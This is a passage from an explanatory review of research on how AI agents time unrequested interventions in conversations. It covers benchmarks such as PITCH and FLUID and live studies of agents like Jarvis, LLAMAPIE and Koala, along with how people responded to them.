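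Users can choose the trade-off between needless interruptions and missed opportunities themselves. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the probabilities at which it would ask or act. Horvitz observes that choosing a threshold implies a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is, even an unstated one. Somebody who wants an agent to speak only when it is at least 80 percent sure is treating a needless interruption as four times as bad as a missed opportunity. Horvitz and colleagues made such choices easier in an email program by adding controls that showed how many interruptions per hour each setting would probably cause.

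Researchers can also estimate the costs. Achlioptas and Horvitz describe studies in which people said how much they would pay to avoid an alert in different situations, and models trained to predict the cost from a person's calendar, computer activity and nearby conversation. What people say they would pay may not match how they feel when an alert arrives, but even rough estimates are useful. In the train example, an agent that wrongly treated the cost and benefit as equal would use a threshold of one half instead of one third, and would choose differently only when the probability fell between the two.

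Agents can also learn from what people do. A user may tell an agent to be quiet after a needless interruption, but won't complain about a helpful remark they never heard, so an agent that learned only from complaints would speak less and less. LookOut partly avoided this problem by watching what users did without its help. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, the program recorded that help would have been relevant for that message. Similarly, if a user asks for a price that a conversational agent already had but didn't mention, the agent could treat the question as a sign that the information would have been relevant earlier.

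## How is the timing of unrequested interventions measured?

Researchers mostly test the timing of an agent's interventions on finished conversations, comparing when the agent chooses to intervene with when people think it should. In the most thorough of these tests, which uses typed group chats, models intervened too early almost half the time.

Since nobody has asked for an intervention, researchers must first decide when the agent should have spoken, and they have done this in several ways.

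### Speak or stay silent

The simplest way to measure timing is to label every turn in a conversation "speak" or "stay silent" and count how often the agent chooses correctly. For *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write typed group discussions based on questions from Yahoo! Answers. In each discussion, an AI participant contributes exactly once, right after a remark that calls for it. In one, a group wonders why the American emergency number is 911, two people credit the Titanic, and the AI corrects them.

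Their main measure of timing is the share of silent turns on which a model stays silent. A version of Llama 3 scored 81.7 percent before training on these discussions and 96.6 percent afterwards. An agent that never spoke would score 100 percent, so the increase shows that training made the model quieter, but not that it learned when to speak.

*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) counts both the times a model speaks when it should stay silent and the times it stays silent when it should speak. The 216,799 examples come from 16,000 synthetic conversations, each among two to six people and an AI. In each example, the model sees the latest messages and must decide whether the AI should speak next. Silence is the right answer in 87 percent of the test examples.

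```
false interruption rate   =  turns on which the agent wrongly speaks
                             ÷  all turns that call for silence
missed intervention rate  =  turns on which the agent wrongly stays silent
                             ÷  all turns that call for speech
```

The table shows the results for three versions of Llama 3.1. The last two columns convert the rates into remarks per 100 turns. The model should speak in 13 of those turns and stay silent in the other 87.

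| Version | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | Wanted remarks | Unwanted remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 73.1% | 12.8% | 11 | 64 |
| Trained on the labels | 4.4% | 52.1% | 6 | 4 |
| Then trained with rewards | 22.7% | 18.6% | 11 | 20 |

Training on the labels made the model so cautious that it missed half the moments when it should have spoken. Nama and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct decisions and an added penalty for false interruptions. The model now spoke at most of the moments it had missed, but about two in three of its remarks were needless. For each extra useful remark, it made about 3.7 extra needless ones. By Horvitz's reasoning, that is an improvement only if missing a useful remark is more than 3.7 times as bad as making a needless one.

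A low number of needless remarks can also be misleading. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) tested agents that comment on live video. One of them, Dispider, made relatively few remarks that matched no reference but scored only 1.09 percent on F1, which also falls when an agent misses moments that called for a remark.

### What a single correct moment leaves out

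A test that accepts only one turn as correct penalises a remark one turn early as much as one twenty turns early. In training, Nama and colleagues gave the model a small bonus for speaking one or two turns early, because they reasoned that an early remark is more useful than none, but their test scores include no such credit. In the friends' call, the hotel prices would have been welcome at several points after Chloe asked about staying in the centre, but a test with a single correct turn would count all but one of those points as wrong.

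Synthetic conversations probably make the right moment too easy to find. In both datasets, researchers instructed the language model to write a clear trigger for the AI's contribution. The label marks where the model put the contribution, since there were no real participants to say when they wanted it. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) found that models given plain instructions write conversations with far less inconsistent and uncollaborative behaviour than human ones. People contradict themselves and ignore each other's questions, and an agent in a real group has to judge whether to step in when they do. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their discussions may lack this unpredictability.

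### Simulated negotiations

The people in a finished conversation can't react to an agent's interventions, so *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated the people too. Language models played the parties in six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, and an AI mediator decided after each turn whether to step in. Another model scored how much the parties agreed as the talks went on. *ProMediate* measured how much agreement rose between the first ten turns and the last ten, and how long the mediator took to speak after agreement dropped.

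They compared a basic mediator with one that looked for signs of trouble, such as misunderstandings and anger, before deciding to speak. These are the results for three attitudes that they assigned to the parties:

| Attitude of the parties | Gain with no mediator | Gain with basic mediator | Gain with trouble-spotting mediator | Delay, basic | Delay, trouble-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 points | 20.1 points | 22.6 points | 6.4 s | 4.0 s |
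| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 points | 14.3 points | 13.3 points | 25.6 s | 5.7 s |
| Competing | 6.8 points | 7.0 points | 10.7 points | 16.0 s | 3.7 s |

The trouble-spotting mediator was faster in every case. It helped most when the parties were competing, but parties who avoided difficult topics reached more agreement without a mediator. Of the three models tested as the mediator in one of the exercises, the fastest, Claude Sonnet 4, produced the smallest gain. The speed of reaction to a disagreement is therefore a poor measure of good timing by itself.

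The mediators also differed in what they said, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from timing. Each figure averages only 30 simulated negotiations, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The delays are hard to interpret because the paper defines them as a number of turns but reports them in seconds.

### Asking the people who were there

PITCH, published by Wang and colleagues in October 2026, tests timing against what real participants wanted. The researchers recruited 89 people, who held 35 unscripted text conversations in groups of two to four, with no agent taking part. Some groups discussed a research topic and others planned a trip or an event.

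After each conversation, the participants reread it and wrote factual messages that an agent could usefully have contributed, such as a list of cheaper seafood restaurants for a group planning to visit Boston. They wrote 384 messages in all. Group members then marked the ideal turn for each message and its acceptable window, from when it first became relevant to when it was last useful, or said that it should never appear. They then saw one another's choices and could revise their own.

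Every agent in the test places the same messages, so no agent's score can drop because a message is badly written or irrelevant. The researchers also removed phrases such as "as you mentioned earlier", which would have revealed where a message belonged.

Participants agreed more about the acceptable window than about the ideal turn. A typical window was about six turns long. For 77 percent of the messages, at least one turn fell inside every participant's window, but they all chose the same ideal turn for only 30 percent. For one message in ten, their ideal turns were spread over 19 turns or more. Some messages had more than one good moment. For example, participants placed a snack suggestion both where the group first mentioned food and where it returned to the subject much later.

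Wang and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them with and without extended reasoning. In the most realistic condition, a replay evaluation, they revealed the conversation one turn at a time and after each turn asked the model whether to send the message now, treating the first "yes" as final. In an easier version, the model could see five turns ahead. In the easiest, it read the whole transcript and picked the best turn.

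| Who decides, and how | Matches someone's ideal turn | Inside someone's window | Inside everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, turn by turn | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Lay people, turn by turn | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only the messages for which the participants' windows overlapped.

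When the models had the whole transcript, their choices suited the group about as well as a participant's own choices did. They can evidently recognise a good moment afterwards but have much more trouble recognising it as it arrives. When they decided turn by turn, they sent 46.4 percent of messages before anyone's window had opened and only 1.0 percent after every window had closed. On average, they spoke 27 percent of the way through a conversation, while participants placed their messages about halfway.

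Letting the models see five turns ahead helped little, probably because when they intervened too early, they were about 15 turns early on average. A text agent could get the same advantage by waiting a few turns and then inserting its message further up the thread, which a spoken agent can't do.

### Are people better at this than models?

Wang and colleagues recruited the lay people in the table online, and they were strangers to the groups. They read the conversations turn by turn and placed the messages under the same restriction as the models. The researchers conclude that the lay people did better, since they matched an ideal turn 23.7 percent of the time, compared with 19.0 percent for the models, and were premature 39.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.4 percent.

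The first of these differences could easily be due to chance. The main text reports 192 placements by 56 people, while an appendix reports 331. With 192 placements, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the true figure for lay people could be from 18 to 30 percent. With 331, the range narrows to 19 to 28 percent, which still overlaps the models' range of 16.5 to 21.7 percent. The uncertainty is probably larger than this because each person contributed several placements.

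The study's design may also have favoured the lay people in two ways. These participants earned a bonus for each message they placed inside a window, and the researchers excluded those who seemed to have chosen the first available turns without reading. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes some of the earliest placements from only the human results.

The comparison between people and models also depends on the model. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, matched an ideal turn 32.8 percent of the time, well above the lay people's score. The study gives strong evidence that prompted models tend to speak too early and that the task is hard for people too, but only weak evidence that people do it better than models.

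### Why the models speak too early

Even an agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one turn can be premature most of the time if its first "yes" is final. Suppose the acceptable window opens at turn 26, the middle of a typical PITCH conversation. The agent has to say "no" 25 times in a row to reach it. If it has a 5 percent chance of saying "yes" on each of those turns, then:

```
chance of speaking too early  =  1 − (1 − 0.05)^25  =  0.72
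```

It therefore speaks too early 72 percent of the time, even though each decision is 95 percent likely to be right. If the chance of a wrong "yes" were 1 percent per turn, it would still speak too early 22 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require a chance of about 0.4 percent per turn.

This is one reason why accuracy on individual turns is a poor guide to timing in a whole conversation. Nama and colleagues' cautious model had a false interruption rate of only 4.4 percent, in exchange for missing half the useful moments. If its errors were spread evenly over the turns, it would still speak too early in about 68 percent of conversations like the one in the example.

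Accumulated random errors can't be the whole explanation, though. If the window lasted 11 turns, an agent that said "yes" at random on 5 percent of turns would still be silent when the window closed in 16 percent of cases. The models in PITCH were this late in only 1 percent of cases, so they must have become much more likely to speak once the message fitted the conversation. Their difficulty seems to be that a message often fits loosely long before anybody wants it.

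The models' explanations support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues had another language model classify 4,349 reasoning records that ended in a "yes". In 92.8 percent, the only reason given was that the message was relevant to the current turn. In 7.0 percent, the model argued that this was the right moment, and in 0.14 percent, or about six records, it considered waiting. The models therefore seldom compared speaking now with speaking a turn later, a comparison that can favor waiting.

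The last figure probably understates how often waiting came up in the models' reasoning, because the researchers classified only the reasoning behind "yes" answers, and a model that decided to wait would have answered "no". The instructions may also have encouraged early answers, since the researchers asked whether to send the message now without mentioning that a later turn might be better. Wang and colleagues suggest testing other instructions, which would show how much of the problem comes from the question rather than the models.

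### Windows built from evidence

A turn is too coarse a unit for some spoken interventions, because a correction may be useful for only a few seconds. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures timing in seconds, using 115 recordings in which an instructor watches through a camera worn by another person and talks that person through a practical task, such as making coffee.

For each intervention by the instructor, the researchers marked three times: when there was first a sign that it might be needed, when there was enough evidence that it was, and when it was last still useful. In one recording, the user begins to reach for a fork when the task calls for a knife. The first sign comes at 81.2 seconds, and the fork is clearly visible at 82.8. The instructor starts to correct the user at 83.4. The window ends at 85.4, about four seconds after the first sign, when the user is already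 reaching for the knife.

They also marked whether each intervention was necessary or optional, because the same event doesn't always call for a remark. Only 13 percent of completed steps needed a remark in recordings where users had read the recipe and worked at their own pace, compared with 66 percent where users depended on the instructor for each step. An agent that announced the next step after every completed step would talk far too much to the independent users.

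An intervention scores highest when the agent starts to speak as soon as there is enough evidence, and it loses credit for being early or late:

```
before there is enough evidence:
    score  =  1 − 0.7 × (seconds early ÷ seconds from first sign to enough evidence)²

after there is enough evidence:
    score  =  √cos(90° × seconds late ÷ seconds from enough evidence to end of usefulness)

outside the window:
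    score  =  0
```

Suppose Ben is making coffee. The first signs that he has picked up the wrong spoon appear at 10 seconds, and the mistake is clear at 14 seconds. At 24 seconds he tips the coffee in, so a correction is no longer useful.

| Agent starts speaking at | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 1 − 0.7 × (2/4)² | 0.83 |
| 14 s | enough evidence | 1.00 |
| 19 s | √cos(45°) | 0.84 |
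| 22 s | √cos(72°) | 0.56 |

In this example, speaking two seconds early lowers the score about as much as speaking five seconds late, because the agent had only four seconds between the first sign and clear evidence but ten seconds after that. The score falls slowly at first, then steeply towards the end of the window. An intervention at the first sign scores 0.3, and any earlier intervention scores 0.

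Zhao and colleagues checked the method against human judgment. They chose six possible starting times for each of 79 remarks by instructors. Three people watched the recording up to each of these times and rated from 0 to 10 how appropriate it would be to make the remark then. Since the words stayed the same, the ratings reflect timing alone.

A curved graded score ranked the six times much as the raters did, with an average correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.65 for a rule that only checks whether the remark falls inside the window. A graded score that declines in a straight line does equally well on this test. The researchers chose the curved version because its values were closer to the actual ratings, with an average error of 0.18, compared with 0.23 for the straight-line version, on a scale from 0 to 1.

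The evidence-based windows are less well supported for interventions than for replies. Zhao and colleagues tested how well these windows separated acceptable times from unacceptable ones, compared with a fixed window from 6 seconds before the instructor spoke to 3 seconds after. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the evidence-based windows scored 0.79 and the fixed window 0.71. Almost all of that advantage came from replies, where the fixed window often allowed the agent to talk over a user who hadn't finished. For interventions, the evidence-based windows scored 0.78 and the fixed window 0.77, a difference that could be due to chance.

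All three raters co-wrote the paper. They couldn't see where the windows began and ended while they rated, but they had helped write the rules for drawing them. Ratings from people who had never seen those rules would be a better test.

### Useful, precise and out of the way

A good timing score for one remark doesn't make an agent pleasant to work with, so Zhao and colleagues use three measures together:

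- **Timely correctness** is the average timing score over all the necessary interventions. A missed or wrong intervention counts as 0.
- **Intervention precision** is the share of everything the agent says that matches a necessary or optional intervention inside its window.
- **Speech overlap** is the share of the user's speaking time during which the agent is also talking.

When an intervention is optional, an agent is not penalized for staying silent, and if it speaks, the intervention still counts towards precision. The agents watched and listened to the recordings in real time. After each opportunity had passed, their record of the conversation showed the human instructor's words instead of their own, so that one mistake could not disrupt everything that followed.

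The table shows timely correctness for interventions that no remark by the user had prompted.

| Agent | Users working at their own pace | Users depending on the instructor |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLM-online | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| JoyAI-VL-Interaction | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| ProAssist | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| FLUID-Agent | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Human instructors | 0.921 | 0.881 |

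FLUID-Agent, which the researchers built themselves, tracks the user's progress and speaks only when it finds specific evidence, such as a mistake or a completed step. It clearly led in the recordings where users depended on the instructor. In the recordings of independent users, Gemini scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini talked over users less in both sets. FLUID-Agent spoke during 21 percent of the independent users' talking time and 15 percent of the dependent users'.

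The large gap between agents and people is partly a result of the method. The human instructors' own remarks defined the test, so what they said was automatically correct and only their timing could lower their scores. Another good instructor might have given different advice and scored much lower. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that an instructor's silence doesn't prove that a remark would have been unwelcome, so some of the agents' remarks that were counted as errors may have been reasonable.

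A more talkative version of FLUID-Agent shows why the measures belong together. In this version, a language model decided every two seconds whether to speak, without first needing a specific kind of evidence. These are the results for users working at their own pace:

| Measure | FLUID-Agent | Talkative version |
|---|---|---|
| Timely correctness of interventions | 0.046 | 0.119 |
| Precision of interventions | 7.2% | 2.0% |
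| Interventions per minute | 1.3 | 14.8 |
| Speech overlap | 21% | 75% |

The talkative version scores more than twice as high on timely correctness. It achieved this by making a remark about every four seconds, mostly repeating itself word for word, and by talking over three-quarters of what the user said.

To test how much of the agents' difficulty was in timing, the researchers told two of them when to speak. Each had to make one remark whenever there was enough evidence for a necessary intervention, and the software silenced it otherwise. Gemini's timely correctness for interventions rose from 0.063 to 0.259, and JoyAI's from 0.023 to 0.127. When the agents also received a description of what the user was doing, their scores rose to 0.354 and 0.178. Timing is therefore a large part of the problem, but even when told when to speak and what the user was doing, both agents usually failed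 to give the right advice.

### What a replayed conversation can't show

The participants in PITCH chose their ideal turns after the conversation was over, so they knew which topics would come back and when the group would decide. An agent deciding live can't know this. Some of the models' low scores must therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting a conversation. The lay people's results support this, although the lay people lacked the participants' knowledge of the group as well as their hindsight. To separate the effect of hindsight from that of knowing the group, researchers would have to ask participants to place messages during their own conversation, which would disturb it.

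Participants disagree about when a message would be welcome, so the scores depend on how many of them it has to suit. The models score 50.5 percent when a message only has to fall inside one person's window and 24.2 percent when it has to suit everybody. The lenient rule is fair if people prefer different moments but would have been fine with any of them, and too generous if a message that helps one person makes another lose their train of thought. PITCH records which turns each person found acceptable, but not how much they would have minded a message at the wrong one.

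Participants also judged each message as if it were the only one. The groups wrote an average of 11 messages per conversation, so an agent that delivered all of them would have spoken about once every six turns. It could have been a nuisance even if each message came at a good moment. The participants had also written the messages to be helpful, and they judged that a message should never appear only 4 percent of the time. PITCH therefore tests the timing of useful messages well, but it is a weak test of whether an agent should speak at all. *Jarvis* tests that choice more directly, with documents that its developers seeded with known facts, predictable gaps and distractors.

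The hardest problem is that an intervention changes what people say next. If an agent mentions hotel prices at turn 12, the friends may start discussing hotels at turn 13. In the recording, they don't discuss hotels until turn 26, so a replay counts the message as premature. The message might have saved them time, or it might equally have derailed the argument about dates, and the recording can't show which. The simulated parties in Liu and colleagues' negotiations do react to the mediator, but their reactions are only a language model's predictions of how people would react.

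The same problem affects the measures for speech. A recorded user keeps talking when the agent interrupts, but a live user might stop to listen, so the measured overlap may differ from the overlap in actual use. Similarly, a live user who was warned about the fork before reaching for it might pick up the knife straight away. In a replay, the user still reaches for the fork, and the warning scores zero because it came before the first sign of a mistake.

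## What happens when agents intervene in live conversations?

People who have tried agents that speak up unasked mostly find the help useful, but many would rather choose when to hear it. *Jarvis* (October 2026), the fullest test of a spoken agent in a group, put an agent into video meetings. The agent usually recognised a problem within two turns, and most of the delay that people noticed came afterwards, while it waited for a chance to speak.

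### How Jarvis decides to speak

Jarvis reads a document the group has shared, then joins their Zoom meeting as an extra participant. It intervenes only over facts that the document can settle. After every turn except backchannels, a language model compares the discussion with the document and looks for false statements, facts that the group needs but nobody has supplied, and claims wrongly attributed to the document.

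Jarvis keeps a list of open problems and counts how often the model reports each one. It speaks only after the count reaches a threshold, which is two by default. The model also checks whether the participants have stated the correct fact themselves, but the software drops the problem only if a separate text check finds the right answer in the last three turns.

Jarvis waits for a mistake to come up again, rather than for a set time to pass, before it prepares a correction. Suppose Ana has shared a railway timetable showing that the last train leaves at nine, and Ben then says it leaves at ten. Jarvis counts the mistake once. If Chloe replies that ten suits her, the count reaches two and Jarvis prepares a correction. If Ana says the train leaves at nine, Jarvis discards the problem. If the friends start talking about dinner, the count stays at one and Jarvis says nothing.

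A correction can be at most 25 words long and must cite a sentence in the document. Jarvis holds it until nobody has spoken for two seconds, and replaces it if a newer intervention is ready before then.

Jarvis stops when somebody talks over it for half a second. If it has spoken for less than two seconds, it starts again at the next opening. After two to five seconds, it resumes from the interrupted sentence. After more than five, it drops the rest, because the group has probably heard enough. It stopped in 51 of 54 test interruptions, after a median of 0.49 seconds.

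### Holding back in synthetic conversations

The developers first tested these decisions on CHI-180-proactive, a dataset they had built that covers 180 papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. For each paper, language models wrote discussions between two researchers, with 24 planted events. The researchers correct only some of their own errors and answer only some of each other's questions, so an agent can't do well by reacting to every error or by always staying silent.

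| Planted event | Number | Correct action | How often Jarvis took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question that nobody answers | 1,800 | Speak | 90.6% |
| Error that nobody corrects | 720 | Speak | 76.9% |
| Error that the speaker corrects | 720 | Stay silent | 96.8% |
| Question that the other researcher answers | 720 | Stay silent | 97% |

When Jarvis did speak about an unanswered question or an uncorrected error, it was at least partly right 95 to 97 percent of the time. Most of the errors it missed were facts taken from a different paper, which it could catch only by detecting that its own document didn't contain them.

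Removing the wait and the check for corrections cut the rate of silence from 96.8 percent to 16 percent. The first figure measures silence after the correction and the second measures silence throughout, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is far too large for the scoring to explain.

Waiting did much more good than harm. Jarvis missed 44 of the 720 uncorrected errors, or 6 percent, because it was waiting for a mistake to come up again.

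The dataset favours this rule, however. Every self-correction comes two turns after the error, and whenever nobody corrects an error, the other researcher goes on to adopt it. In a real group, people may hear a mistake once, believe it and never mention it again, in which case Jarvis would stay silent.

### Live meetings

For the live study, 23 people joined 14 Zoom sessions of about an hour to discuss a research paper they had read. A member of the research team led every session and made false statements from a prepared sheet. The participants knew there would be planted errors, but not which ones.

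The groups were very small. *Jarvis* lists nine sessions with three people and five with two. These group sizes match the total of 23 participants only if they include the researcher in every session. So in five sessions, Jarvis apparently joined a conversation between the researcher and one participant.

Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times, and 85 percent of these decisions came within two turns of the problem. All but one of the interventions were at least partly correct, and the group never heard the wrong one. But the 85 percent leaves out problems that Jarvis never raised, just as an average latency leaves out missed replies. The developers also counted every problem that came up in the sessions:

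| Problem | Number | Jarvis acted | A person resolved it first | Nobody resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 84 | 52 | 10 | 22 |
| Participants' own error | 32 | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| Question or missing fact | 107 | 84 | 5 | 18 |

Jarvis acted on 59 percent of the 32 errors participants made themselves and 62 percent of the planted ones. The planted errors therefore don't seem to have been unusually easy to catch, although 32 is a small sample.

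People corrected only 14 of the 116 errors before Jarvis acted, so the live study provides little evidence on whether waiting spares a group needless corrections. Many of the planted errors concerned details deep in the paper that participants usually couldn't have corrected. Friends discussing their own plans might correct each other far more often.

The developers also tested an eager version of Jarvis, which intervened the first time it detected a problem, and a patient version, which waited for three detections. The eager version made 40 interventions and the patient one 20, but participants' ratings didn't clearly favor either. Every session had the same five parts in the same order, so the patient version always came last, when people were most used to the agent. Of the 23 participants, 14 thought Jarvis had intervened about the right amount over the whole study, five thought it had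 intervened too much, and four too little.

### Waiting for permission

In the first part of each session, Jarvis spoke at the first two-second silence. In the second part, it raised its Zoom hand and waited for someone to say "Go ahead, agent". Participants found the raised hand less intrusive, rating it 4.70 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.57 for direct speech, where 5 means not at all intrusive.

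When asked to choose, ten people preferred hand-raising, five preferred direct speech and eight said it depends. The developers conclude that participants preferred hand-raising, but the evidence for this is weak. Ten is fewer than half of the participants, a split of ten to five could easily be due to chance, and everyone had tried direct speech first.

When the agent had to raise its hand before speaking, the median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds and the slowest tenth took more than 50 seconds, because people let the current speaker finish before calling on it. Nine interventions expired before anybody responded. The researcher leading the session gave permission, so these times partly reflect how one person ran the meetings.

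An intervention can become useless while the agent waits for permission to speak. In ten cases, somebody stated the fact before Jarvis could, nearly always during this wait. In one session, the researcher corrected a figure to 90 participants, and Jarvis gave the same number three seconds later. In another, the group wondered how a device transmitted sound. They were discussing a survey by the time Jarvis had permission to answer, but it explained the transmission anyway.

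A faster language model would barely help here, since the agent would have its answer half a second sooner but still have to wait for permission to speak. Repeating the check for corrections just before speaking would help more. Zhao and colleagues' agent for practical tasks can already hold or discard a prepared remark as new evidence comes in.

Jarvis showed its pending answer on screen while its hand was up. Some participants also avoided the wait by reading the answer and sometimes saying it themselves instead of giving the agent a turn.

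### Waiting for silence

Even an agent that speaks without permission has to wait for a pause. If Jarvis waits for two seconds of silence, a lively group may never give it a chance to speak, because the usual gap between speakers is far shorter. The developers didn't report how long it waited in the direct-speech part.

Suppose the friends' call has a silence every three seconds, and the lengths of these silences follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.4 seconds. Then:

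```
share of silences longer than 2 s  =  e^(−2/0.4)  =  0.7%
average time between openings      =  3 s ÷ 0.0067  =  about 7 minutes
```

By then the friends may have booked dinner for half past nine, and Jarvis may have replaced its correction about the train with something newer. If Jarvis needed only one second of silence, it would get a chance to speak more than once a minute, but it would also interrupt more often when somebody was only pausing to think.

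Participants rated Jarvis's timing about equally with and without hand-raising. But a research discussion over Zoom probably has more long silences than a call between friends, so the two-second rule may suit slow meetings and fail in fast ones. An agent could adjust the wait to the group's usual rhythm, or raise its hand only when it can't find an opening, but the study tested neither.

An agent that speaks to the whole group can also make people uncomfortable. One participant said that being corrected "over and over" was "a little embarrassing". When asked where they would not want the agent, participants most often named formal or high-stakes settings such as presentations and interviews.

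### Whispering to one person

An agent that speaks privately to one person can avoid both the wait for an opening and the public correction. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that whispers one to three words through a headset that leaves the wearer's ears open. A small language model follows the conversation and decides at each silence whether the wearer needs help. If so, a larger model either writes the words or overrides the decision and cancels the whisper.

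Fifteen people tested the agent's whispered help. Each spent three to five minutes studying a topic, such as quantum mechanics or the life of an invented person, then had a conversation in which they had to answer one easy question and two difficult ones. They did this without help, with the whispers, and with GPT-4o open in a browser.

| Help available | Correct answers | Average time before answering | Disruption (1 to 5) |
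|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 3.3 s | not rated |
| Whispers | 86.7% | 4.9 s | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o in a browser | 88.9% | 13.4 s | 4.7 |

The whispers helped almost as much as looking up the answer in a browser, and they added only 1.6 seconds to the average wait, compared with about ten for the browser. Five people also tried asking GPT-4o aloud, which took 11.7 seconds on average. Participants found this even more disruptive because everyone could hear the request.

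This is good evidence that a whisper can be quicker than a request, but the timing was easy in these conversations because a difficult question followed by hesitation is an obvious moment to help. Only the wearers rated the disruption, so the study doesn't show how the other person felt about waiting almost five seconds for an answer.

In a separate test on recordings of mock job interviews, where people weren't expecting help, the assistant whispered after 5.8 percent of turns, compared with about 15 percent in the synthetic conversations used to develop it. A version of the small model that couldn't see its own earlier whispers tried to help two to three times as often. Jarvis kept a record of what it had said, but 11 of its live interventions still repeated something from earlier.

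A whisper might suit corrections particularly well. If an agent told only Ben "nine, not ten", he could correct himself, as people usually prefer to do. But he may not pass the correction on to the others, and if he does, they can't tell that it came from an agent.

In an older study of text chat, Do, Kong, Lee and Bailey (2022) tested ways for a chatbot to encourage quiet group members to contribute. A private message to one person was the most effective method and the one people preferred. Participants also found it less intrusive and less embarrassing when the chatbot went through another group member instead of contacting the quiet person directly.

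### Giving the group the controls

A group can also decide in advance how freely an agent may speak, rather than deciding each time the agent raises its hand. Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* using Koala, an agent that joins typed brainstorming sessions in the workplace chat program Slack. Six groups of three IBM employees brainstormed for three minutes without Koala, then with a version that answered only when addressed, and then with one that also contributed unasked.

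Thirteen of the 18 participants preferred the version of Koala that answered only when prompted, and nobody preferred to work without Koala. Participants found the unprompted version distracting and too talkative. Its speed was part of the problem. One participant felt the group had "lost the race against the machines", and another suggested that Koala wait so that people could answer first.

Nine months later, 14 of the same people tried a new version with a control panel. They could turn off unprompted contributions, set how valuable an idea had to be before Koala posted it, shorten long messages, or move Koala's messages into side threads. They rated the controls 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness, but no group turned off the unprompted contributions.

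Participants may have changed their minds because the new Koala behaved better and gave them less reason to silence it, rather than because of the controls. Houde and colleagues had also switched to a newer language model and instructed it not to dominate the conversation, and participants found the new Koala quieter before they had seen the control panel.

Participants also had some difficulties with the controls. One person assumed that a "high" threshold would make Koala speak more, but it made Koala speak less. Only one group had a member who changed the settings unprompted, and that person worried about having imposed the change on a colleague. Three groups moved Koala's messages into threads to reduce the distraction, but then had to search several threads to keep up. Wang and colleagues' suggestion that a text agent could place a late message further up the conversation could run into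 a similar problem, because people may not look there.

A setting like this takes up none of the group's time during the conversation, but it applies to every remark alike. If the friends tell their agent to stay quiet because they don't want restaurant suggestions, they may also miss the warning about the train. Hand-raising lets them judge each remark, but it adds a wait.

Not everyone prefers quiet agents. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) cites one study in which brainstorming groups wanted more unprompted contributions from the AI, and another in which people preferred a proactive agent when they were short of time. Koala's first version contributed a great deal, so its groups may have objected to the amount rather than to unprompted help itself.

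### When a coach should give advice

An agent talking with one person still has to choose when to offer advice, even though it doesn't have to compete with others for a turn to speak. It may not know enough about the person to recommend something right away, but the person may lose patience if it keeps asking questions.

*Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five chatbot coaches that took different approaches to when to make recommendations. Each of 31 people talked to all five about a concern such as sleep or fitness (155 conversations in total). One coach was directive and offered solutions from the start. Two were interrogative and asked many questions before recommending anything. The other two were facilitative. After each message, their software decided whether it was time to make a recommendation and whether the conversation had reached a reasonable end.

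| Coaching style | People who ranked it first or second | Conversations that ended by force |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitative | 58–61% | 16–19% |
| Directive | 42% | 26% |
| Interrogative | 3–35% | 58–71% |

In most conversations with the interrogative coaches, the participant saw no point in continuing and cut the conversation short. Some participants felt these coaches had lost sight of the original problem, and one found the conversation one-sided. About two-thirds of participants ranked a facilitative coach first.

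These results support asking a few questions before giving advice, but they don't isolate the effect of timing. The coaches also differed in what they asked and how they phrased it, and the experiment didn't test the same recommendation at different points in the conversation.

Experience may affect how soon people want advice. Of the people who had used chatbots a fair amount, 29 percent ranked the directive coach first, while none of the less experienced people did. Judging from the percentages, the less experienced group had only seven people, so this could be chance. In the live study of Jarvis, people who used a voice assistant at least monthly were also more willing to have the agent in their own meetings, averaging 4.00 out of 5 compared with 2.78 for people who never used one. People who volunteer to test agents may therefore tolerate interventions better than the colleagues who would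 have to share a meeting with one.

### Short trials and narrow roles

*Group conversational agents* (Yeo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies and found that the agents mostly had one narrow role for a short time, such as encouraging participation or settling a conflict. Jarvis and Koala were similarly limited, as Jarvis checked facts for about an hour and Koala contributed ideas for three minutes at a time.

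Yeo and colleagues also found the same conflicts between design goals in many of the studies. A visible agent is less discreet, and an agent that takes more initiative leaves the group less autonomy. Whispering favours discretion, because the others don't know what the agent said, while hand-raising favours autonomy, because the group can refuse to listen. Since these conflicts recur across the field, one way of entering a conversation is unlikely to suit every group.

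Short trials can't show how people's reactions change over time. A group might learn to call on Jarvis sooner, which would shorten the wait for permission, or it might start ignoring the raised hand. People might also check facts less carefully once they expect an agent to correct them. That would be risky with Jarvis, which acted on only about 60 percent of the errors in the live meetings, so a statement it doesn't challenge may still be false.
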